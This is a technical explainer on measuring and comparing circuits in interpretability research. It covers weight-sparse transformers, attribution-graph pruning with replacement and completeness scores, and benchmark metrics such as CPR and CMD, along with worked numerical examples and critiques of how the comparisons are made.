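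When comparing variants of their own method, Bian and colleagues give less weight to the smallest circuits because all of them had a high KL divergence. Ignoring circuits that don't work is reasonable, but researchers should set the minimum faithfulness before they see the curves. Otherwise they could exclude the sizes at which their method does worse than others.

### Training a model to have small circuits

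The searches so far look for circuits in a model as it is. Gao and colleagues instead trained models to have small circuits. Their weight-sparse transformers are similar to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

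To measure circuit size, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

To find each circuit, the method learns a mask parameter for every node. A node is on if its parameter is above zero. Otherwise it is off, and its activation is fixed at its average over the training text. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on. The on-off rule has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

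After training the masks, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss of 0.15. At this loss, the circuit typically assigns the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two answers would give a loss of 0.69. Because pruned models are often badly calibrated, they also rescale and shift the final logits, though they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

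The search is sensitive to its settings, which were tuned for every combination of model and task over 32 rounds of eight pruning runs. The first rounds generally gave poor results, and the last ones gave much better results. A less thorough search would have made the circuits look larger. Learning the masks also produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, at every target loss.

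Their main result compares a weight-sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, taking the geometric mean across tasks.

Part of that difference may come from how the search counts edges. It removes nodes, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, 20 input channels and 20 neurons have 400 edges between them, even if most of the weights hardly matter. A search that could remove individual edges might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

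### Two different trade-offs

The 16-fold result comes from a trade-off within each model. Gao and colleagues keep the model fixed, vary the target loss and record the circuit's size. A circuit needs more edges to reach a lower loss, and they could make it as accurate as they liked by adding more.

They also plot a trade-off across models, with the target fixed at 0.15. Each point shows one model's average circuit size against its pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how capable the whole model is, not how faithful its circuits are, so this plot doesn't show a frontier between sparsity and faithfulness.

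In the second plot, setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed makes circuits smaller but the model less capable, which moves the model along the frontier. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed moves the frontier itself, because circuits get smaller and the model becomes more capable. Doubling the width gives twice as many neurons and four times as many entries in each matrix, so each neuron has half as many nonzero weights on average, and training can place those weights in more positions.

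Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it is not a substitute for making the model wider. Making activations sparser helped at first, but beyond some point other models had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

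Circuit size also doesn't capture everything that makes a model easy to understand. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values, like a switch. If so, a person would not have to explain why the node is sometimes strongly active and sometimes weakly active. The results were noisy, but this change generally harmed circuits less when the model had more nonzero weights. Using fewer nonzero weights, which made circuits smaller, therefore tended to make their nodes harder to describe as on or off.

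### What the circuits look like

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also explains for a general audience:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

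The circuit is small partly because of manual work. Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed by hand the leftover nodes that the automatic search had missed. The 9 edges are therefore not typical of the counts behind the 16-fold result.

In the necessity test mentioned earlier, removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage.

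The bracket task is a stronger test because its circuit predicts a mistake. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also led the sparse model to treat a flat list as nested, as the circuit predicts.

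This circuit is more complicated than its simplified version, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges but omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The channels in the main mechanism have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted nodes add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

### Applying the idea to existing models

Weight-sparse training doesn't explain models already in use, and deleting weights from a finished model may not make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* pruned two image models and found their circuits did not become simpler. The paper suggests that weight-sparse training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning only removes parts of a computation that developed without that constraint. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* reports more success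 from fitting sparse factors to an existing model's weights.

Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one. Small layers called bridges convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards good predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In the string task, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change worked less well for predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon. These experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but because each tests only one node, they don't establish that the dense model has the same circuit.

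## Pruning and scoring an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas a circuit for a task has to work on many. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it and then score how much of the prediction the remaining graph accounts for.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with a model and a cross-layer transcoder that imitates its MLP layers, though the same steps work with neurons or with a separate transcoder for each layer. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token position takes from earlier ones) and the numbers that each normalisation step divides by. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and hold the recorded values fixed. The only nonlinear steps left are inside the features, so one feature's direct effect on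 another is a simple multiplication.

Because the transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output, as a constant, at every layer and token position. Each constant is an error node in the graph. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

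The weight of an edge is

edge weight = activation of the source × connection strength

The connection strength is the sum of the contributions from every route between the source and the target that doesn't pass through another feature, whether the route runs along the residual stream or through attention heads. If the source has an activation of 5 and the strength is 0.6, the edge weight is 3. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, these values are exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. Edge attribution patching only estimates effects from gradients.

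### Adding up influence over all paths

Some features affect the output mainly through other features, so the weight of a node's direct edge to the output is a poor measure of its importance. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence over all paths to the output. They divide the absolute value of each edge weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node, so that each weight becomes a share of that node's input.

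The invented graph below has five nodes: a token, two features, an error node and the output.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token to feature 1 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Error to feature 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Feature 1 to feature 2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Error to feature 2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 to output | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Feature 2 to output | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| Token to output | 0.1 | 0.02 |

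The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths between them. The token has three:

- directly to the output: 0.02
- through feature 1: 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624
- through feature 1 and then feature 2: 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.096

Its influence is therefore 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.90 for feature 1, 0.26 for the error node and 0.20 for feature 2.

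For a large graph, matrix algebra does this in one step. If P is the table of shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source, then P² contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, P³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is

P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

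Because influence is computed from absolute values, it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output's score. Feature 2 lowers the score, but its influence is still 0.20. Two features that contribute 5 and −5 to the same node would both have a large influence on it, even though their contributions cancel out.

### Pruning to 80% and 98%

The usual rule has two steps. The first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a combined 80% of the total influence. It always keeps the output node. In the example, the total is 2.10. Feature 1 has 43% of it, and adding the token brings the sum to 78%. Adding the error node would raise the sum to 90%, so the rule drops the error node and feature 2.

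The second step recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes. The output now gets 0.975 of its input from feature 1 and 0.025 from the token, and feature 1 gets all of its input from the token. Each edge's score is its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, with the output's influence set to 1. The edges into and out of feature 1 score 0.975 each, and the direct edge from the token to the output scores 0.025. The first two make up 98.7% of the total, which meets the 98% threshold, so this step removes the direct edge too. The remaining graph is a chain from the token through feature 1 to the output.

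Keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the prediction. Most of the token's influence passes through feature 1, so the total counts it at both nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable. At these settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They give an example of how the node threshold affects a graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

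| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Training the transcoder to have fewer active features also makes the graph smaller. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint review by several research groups, describes experiments that combined this with pruning in different proportions. The best results came from training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning down to the target size.

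### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches the output without passing through an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so this equals the tokens' total influence, which is 0.74 in the unpruned example. The other 0.26 starts at the error node. The replacement score is different from replacement fidelity, which is how closely the rebuilt model's predictions match the original's when nothing corrects its errors.

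The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the shares are 1.00 for the output, 0.80 for feature 1 and 0.60 for feature 2, so the score is

(1 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.90 + 0.20) = 0.88

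Researchers score a pruned graph by counting the removed features as error. With feature 2 removed, a fifth of the output's input comes from error. If we ignore the removed edge, the replacement score falls to 0.64 and the completeness score to 0.80.

The score also depends on how researchers merge removed features into the error. Lindsey and colleagues describe adding each removed feature's contribution to that of the error node at the same layer and position, then taking absolute values. If two removed features there contribute 3 and −3 to the output, they add nothing to the error, whereas taking absolute values first would add 6.

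The replacement score is stricter because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence free of error, and a four-step path keeps 41%. Cross-layer transcoders do better on this score partly because each of their features can write to many later layers, which makes paths shorter. On an analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for transcoders trained on each layer separately. On another prompt, the two had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

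The replacement score can fall even when another measure improves. Lindsey and colleagues report an experiment in which training GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's predictions improved the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who built the training library *CLT-Forge*, found that training on the replacement score itself gave unstable and noisy results.

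### Comparing transcoders on 100 prompts

The scores are most useful for comparing transcoders on the same model and prompts. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, did this for four cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, and they differ in how they choose which features are active:

- Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in each layer, or 360 in total.
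- Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers together.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget across all the tokens in a training batch, then switches to fixed thresholds after training.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalises the model for having too many active features.

On each of the 100 prompts, the model predicts the right next token, but with a probability below about 82%. Zhuo and colleagues also required the token to be fairly rare and not to appear earlier in the prompt.

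| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The first and last rows give the clearest comparison because both methods have 360 active features. Choosing those features across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04. Cross-Layer TopK used 12 to 14 features in most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

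JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but ranks second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. They had aimed for 360 active features per token, but the penalty fades near the target and the number stalled at 452. A 20-token prompt therefore has about 9,040 feature nodes instead of 7,200. The scores in the table don't establish that JumpReLU is better than Per-Layer TopK, because JumpReLU might score lower with 360 active features.

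The evidence that Cross-Layer TopK outperforms JumpReLU is stronger, since Cross-Layer TopK scores higher with 20% fewer features. But the differences in completeness are small, and Zhuo and colleagues report averages without the variation between prompts.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models are much smaller, and the prompts and numbers of active features may also differ, so the transcoders aren't necessarily better than Cross-Layer TopK.

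### Choosing which features to keep

Influence is one way to rank features for pruning. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared five others on cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using the name-completion task and a task about Python documentation. For each prompt, they kept between 50 and 800 feature occurrences, counting a feature twice if it was active at two token positions. They then measured how far the reduced model's prediction was from the original's.

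The simplest method keeps the features with the largest activations. Another ablates one feature at a time and ranks them by the effect. Feature attribution patching (FAP) applies edge attribution patching's slope-based estimate to features. Relevance patching replaces the slopes with coefficients from rules for tracing an output back through the network.

The last method, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features near the cutoff by testing them together with features that FAP has already ranked highly. It calculates

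synergy = effect of both features − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

If two features each recover 0.1 of the task score alone and 0.4 together, their synergy is 0.2, and the method moves the borderline feature up the ranking. If each recovers 0.5 alone and the two still recover only 0.5 together, they are redundant and their synergy is −0.5. The method ignores negative values, so redundant features keep their original rank.

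These are the KL divergences for name completion in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | 50 kept | 100 kept | 200 kept | 400 kept | 800 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Ablating one at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

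The choice of method matters most for small graphs. FAP-Synergy with 50 features did as well as FAP with 75. With 400 or more features, the last three methods performed almost equally well, because a budget that large includes most of the important features however they are ordered. The first two methods still did worse at these sizes.

The measure of faithfulness also affects the comparison. With 50 features, FAP and relevance patching had almost the same KL divergence, but FAP recovered 27% of the logit difference and relevance patching 15%. With 200 features, they recovered 43% and 37%, and with 400 the gap had almost disappeared.

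Ablating features one at a time worked fairly well at 50 features but hardly improved after that. Chen and colleagues found that removing a single feature often had no effect, because other features carried the same information or compensated for the loss. On an average prompt, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect. The method can't rank the rest, so it selects among them at random. It is also slow, taking more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt, whereas FAP takes one forward and one backward pass.

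Even the best small graphs reproduced the model's output poorly. If the original model were certain of its answer, a KL divergence of 1.12 would mean that the reduced model gave that answer a probability of about 33%. Chen and colleagues point out that it would take about 4,000 randomly chosen features to match FAP's result with 100. That is nearly all of the 4,188 active feature occurrences in an average Llama prompt, so the comparison mostly shows that removing even a few features at random makes the graph much less faithful.

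Even when the graph for each prompt is small, explaining a whole task can require interpreting many features. When estimating the cost of labeling the features, Chen and colleagues found that about 4,400 different Llama features remained after pruning for at least one of 2,000 name-completion prompts.

### What the scores leave out

Both scores measure only the rebuilt model, so they don't show whether the original works the same way. If a transcoder reproduced every MLP output perfectly, there would be no error nodes and every unpruned graph would score 1 on both, even if the transcoder calculated those outputs quite differently. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while a cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain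 of Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. If the original model uses the longer process, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the original and rebuilt models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. On 20 prompts, they also ablated features in the original model and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence values, so influence is a reasonable guide to what to test. However, part of the agreement comes from the set-up, because fixing attention almost guarantees that direct effects between features match the graph.

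Fixing the attention patterns also hides some of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the output "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model looked there because the name had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the correct option without showing how the model knew it was correct. These omissions don't lower either score, because both scores measure only where the input to features and outputs came from. Zhuo and colleagues' dataset probably includes few cases like "Aunt Sally", since it excludes prompts that already contain the answer.

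A standard attribution graph also leaves out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. This suppression can be the reason the model answers at all, but the graph omits it because the suppressed features are inactive.

A higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful set of features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features automatically for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their 458 grouped features had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for 21 hand-picked features. On prompts about 49 other states, they then tried to change the answer to Austin by suppressing features for the original state and strengthening the Dallas ones. The automatic groups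 succeeded for 40 states and the hand-picked features for 38. Features chosen only for their high influence succeeded for at most 6, even when they had more total influence than the automatic groups.

One likely reason is that many influential features help produce any answer of the right kind. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a similar reason for sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Features for the planned word carried only a small share of the influence, probably because much of the rest went through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely. But when Hanna and Ameisen set the planned-word features to zero, the models became worse at choosing "an".

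## Drawing the frontier and comparing different decompositions

A single graph gives only one combination of size and error, so a researcher comparing two methods needs the best combinations that each can reach. The result can still depend on how the researcher summarises those combinations and on what each method was trained to do.

### Finding the frontier

Suppose a researcher runs one method at five settings and gets these results:

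| Edges | Rise in CE loss | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.25 | No, another setting with 200 edges has a smaller rise |
| 400 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.12 | No, the setting with 400 edges is better on both measures |

To find the frontier, we sort the settings by number of edges, putting the smaller rise first to break ties. We then go down the list and keep each setting whose rise is smaller than every rise above it. Here the rises are 0.30, 0.15, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.12, so we keep the first, second and fourth settings.

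On a plot of loss against edges, steps are a safer way to join the points than straight lines. A straight line from 200 to 400 edges would suggest a loss increase of 0.125 at 300 edges, but the smallest increase obtained with 300 edges or fewer is 0.15.

Suppose a second method raises the loss by 0.20 with 150 edges and by 0.12 with 300. If a rise of 0.20 is acceptable, the second method needs 150 edges and the first needs 200. If the limit is 0.15, the second needs 300 and the first still needs 200. Neither method dominates the other, so a claim that one needs fewer edges should state the rise in loss at which this is true.

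### Sweeps, seeds and held-out data

The points come from a sweep, a series of runs that differ in one setting. Circuit sizes can range from tens of edges to tens of thousands, so it makes sense to space them by a constant factor, such as two. A fair comparison also requires a similar amount of tuning for each method, because a poorly tuned method looks worse than it is.

Training and some searches start from random numbers, so a repeated run can give a different result. Suppose two more runs at the 400-edge setting give rises of 0.14 and 0.15, and two more at the 500-edge setting give 0.11 and 0.13. The averages are then 0.13 and 0.12, so the 500-edge setting belongs on the frontier after all. Plotting only the best run at each setting would hide this and favour whichever method had more runs.

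Choosing the best of many settings likewise favors those that scored well by chance, which is another reason to report scores on new prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides training, validation and public test sets for each task and keeps a second test set private. Researchers upload their circuits for scoring on the private set, which for name completion contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

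### The area under the curve

It is common to reduce a whole curve to one number, the area under it. Mueller and colleagues define two such scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and f(k) is the normalised faithfulness at that size, which is 0 with everything ablated and 1 for the full model. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model. If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as if circuits of every size matched the model, while CMD is 0.2.

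Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, they multiply the average of the two faithfulness values by the difference between the sizes, then add up the results.

CPR has no upper limit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for name completion in Gemma-2-2B, using one form of EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for ranking edges. The same method has a CMD of 0.04, which is close to a perfect match. The two scores can't describe the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. The CPR circuits probably keep only edges that help with the task, while the CMD circuits also keep strong edges that hurt. A method can therefore score well on both metrics without finding a single circuit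 that does.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding edges with negative effects, since including them lowers faithfulness. This objection is fair if the goal is to list everything that affects the task. It is weaker if the circuit is supposed to stand in for the model, because a small circuit that includes the negative edges without the positive ones they offset behaves differently from the model.

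Both scores mostly measure large circuits, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants small ones. The range from 50% to 100% of the edges contributes half of the total weight, and the range below 1% contributes a hundredth. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1% and a faithfulness of 1 from 2% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.015, which is among the best scores for name completion (0.01 to 0.03), even though its circuits with up to about 320 edges in GPT-2 small would be useless.

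For scale, random rankings of the edges, used as a control, have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the model and task. A faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% would give a CMD of 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues found that a form of EAP-IG did best on average. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, instead of estimating it from gradients, gave a CMD of 0.02 for name completion in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. They suggest this is because the exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Methods that rank whole nodes scored poorly, probably because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges when the circuit includes the node.

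Later entries changed how edges are selected. One team in the shared task dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. Instead of adding edges greedily, it then used integer programming to search for the best combination. On name completion in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, it was 0.45, compared with 0.13 or 0.14. The private test set for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so small differences there mean little, but this difference is large. Repeated runs also help in judging small differences. Arora and colleagues averaged their CMD scores over three random seeds.

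### One pair of curves, several verdicts

The September 2026 study of adversarial training, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, is a good example of how much a verdict can depend on the summary. It compares an ordinary GPT-2 small with an adversarially trained one, both more than 99% accurate at name completion. These are the faithfulness scores at some of the 16 sizes it tested:

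| Edges kept | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The curves cross between 512 and 1,000 edges. The study reports areas of 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, which favours the ordinary model. (The maximum is about 10.4, so neither is close to perfect.) But the study calculates the area on a logarithmic axis, where going from 1 edge to 2 counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. About 60% of that axis covers circuits with 512 edges or fewer. On a linear axis like MIB's, where the maximum is 1, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 for the ordinary model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, which favours the adversarially trained model.

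A faithfulness target avoids the choice of axis, but the result depends on the exact target and on which circuit sizes were tested. The ordinary model met the 90% target with 4,000 edges but had already reached 0.89 with 2,000, so a change of 0.01 would have halved its circuit. The search tested only certain sizes, so the true crossing points lie between 2,001 and 4,000 edges for the ordinary model and between 513 and 1,000 for the other. The ratio of their sizes could therefore be anything from about 2 to about 8.

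The curves also do not rise steadily. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. The study uses the first size that meets a target, so it records 2,000 edges for this model at the 95% target, even though the 4,000-edge circuit misses that target.

The direction of the result is better supported than the exact ratio. At 90% and 95%, all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks needed fewer edges than the ordinary one, and a model trained on a different body of text needed fewer than its own control. However, those four models share a single control, and the study ran each circuit search once, on one set of 200 prompts.

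The area also depends on how a circuit is assembled. The highest-ranked edges may not form a connected graph, so the study also rebuilt its name-completion circuits with a greedy procedure that keeps the graph connected. The area for EAP-IG rose by 0.81, three times the 0.27 gap between the two models. The rebuild was meant to check whether EAP-IG still beat another way of ranking edges, and it did. This result doesn't show whether connected circuits would rank the two models in the same order.

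### Parameter subcomponents against transcoders

In that study, both models have the same kinds of units. Comparing different decompositions is harder because their units differ. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter subcomponents with cross-layer transcoders and with transcoders trained separately for each layer. They replaced all four MLP layers of their small model at once and plotted the rise in CE loss against three counts:

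- active units per module, where a module is one transcoder layer or one weight matrix
- active units involved in reconstructing each MLP's output
- total active parameters.

The second count allows for the fact that a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and that each MLP has two weight matrices with their own subcomponents. If every module had ten active units, the counts would be roughly:

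| Decomposition | Per module | Per MLP output, on average | Active parameters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 10 | 10 | 61,440 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 10 | 25 | 107,520 |
| Parameter subcomponents | 10 | 20 | 307,200 |

Under the last count, subcomponents come out ahead only if they preserve the model's predictions with far fewer active units than transcoders. With each method trained in its standard way, subcomponents dominated both kinds of transcoder under all three counts.

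Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this test is arguably somewhat unfair to the transcoders. The subcomponents are trained to preserve the model's final predictions, and the rise in CE loss measures something close to that. Transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output, including parts that may hardly affect the predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. When several layers are replaced, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. They trained some transcoders each way and others with only one layer replaced at a time, then tested each kind under the other conditions too.

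| Decomposition and training | Rise in CE loss, tested as trained | Rise in CE loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with original inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
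| Parameter subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 in every test | 0.32 to 0.42 in every test |

The subcomponents no longer dominate. With 16 active features, transcoders trained and tested on original inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. These transcoders have about 98,000 active parameters, while the subcomponents would have about 260,000 if each MLP matrix had 8.5 active subcomponents, the average over all the model's matrices. By this estimate, the transcoders are better on both loss and active parameters in that test.

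The last column shows why Bushnaq and colleagues still prefer subcomponents. A transcoder that accurately copied its MLP should work with either kind of input. The large losses suggest that the transcoders instead learned to compensate for each other's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues think the subcomponents have somewhat higher loss, as one would expect, because they don't do this.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the tests aren't neutral, because subcomponent training removes random parts of random matrices and so already includes situations much like all three. Transcoders trained on a mixture of inputs might also be more stable. The large losses occurred in transcoders trained on final predictions, so they aren't evidence that ordinary transcoders have the same weakness.

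The training objective also affects how reproducible and interpretable the learned units are. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with different random seeds and measured the cosine similarity between each unit and its nearest counterpart in the other run. The average was 0.81 for standard per-layer transcoders but 0.44 for those trained on final predictions. For the subcomponents, it was 0.48 for the vectors they write and 0.52 for the vectors they read, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on final predictions also had less coherent features, judging by how well a language model could spot an example that didn't belong with the others. Matching the objectives makes the loss comparison fairer, but it means using transcoders that are less reproducible and harder to interpret than the ones researchers normally use.

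### Matching the rebuilt models first

Yan and colleagues take a different approach to making comparisons fair. They generally compare circuits from Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), their sparse factorisation method described earlier, with other circuits only when differences in CE loss before pruning are within their limit of 0.001.

In their main experiment, every method replaces the same matrix, the second one in a middle MLP layer of GPT-2 small:

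| Replacement | Rise in CE loss before pruning | Tokens used to fit it | Edges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, half the nonzero weights | 0.0009 | 16,384 | 1,536 on average |
| SWD, a quarter of the nonzero weights | 0.0083 | 16,384 | 768 on average |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 0.0005 | 2.05 million | up to 3,840 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 0.0010 | 2.05 million | up to 3,840 |
| Parameter subcomponents | 0.0009 | 4.19 million | up to 3,840 |

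All the replacements except the sparser SWD are within the limit. On four tasks, the matched SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than the transcoders or the subcomponents, and it needed less than 1% of the data to fit. The same held in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. In the largest model, though, two of the non-SWD replacements were outside the limit, with losses 0.0011 and 0.0023 above that of the denser SWD.

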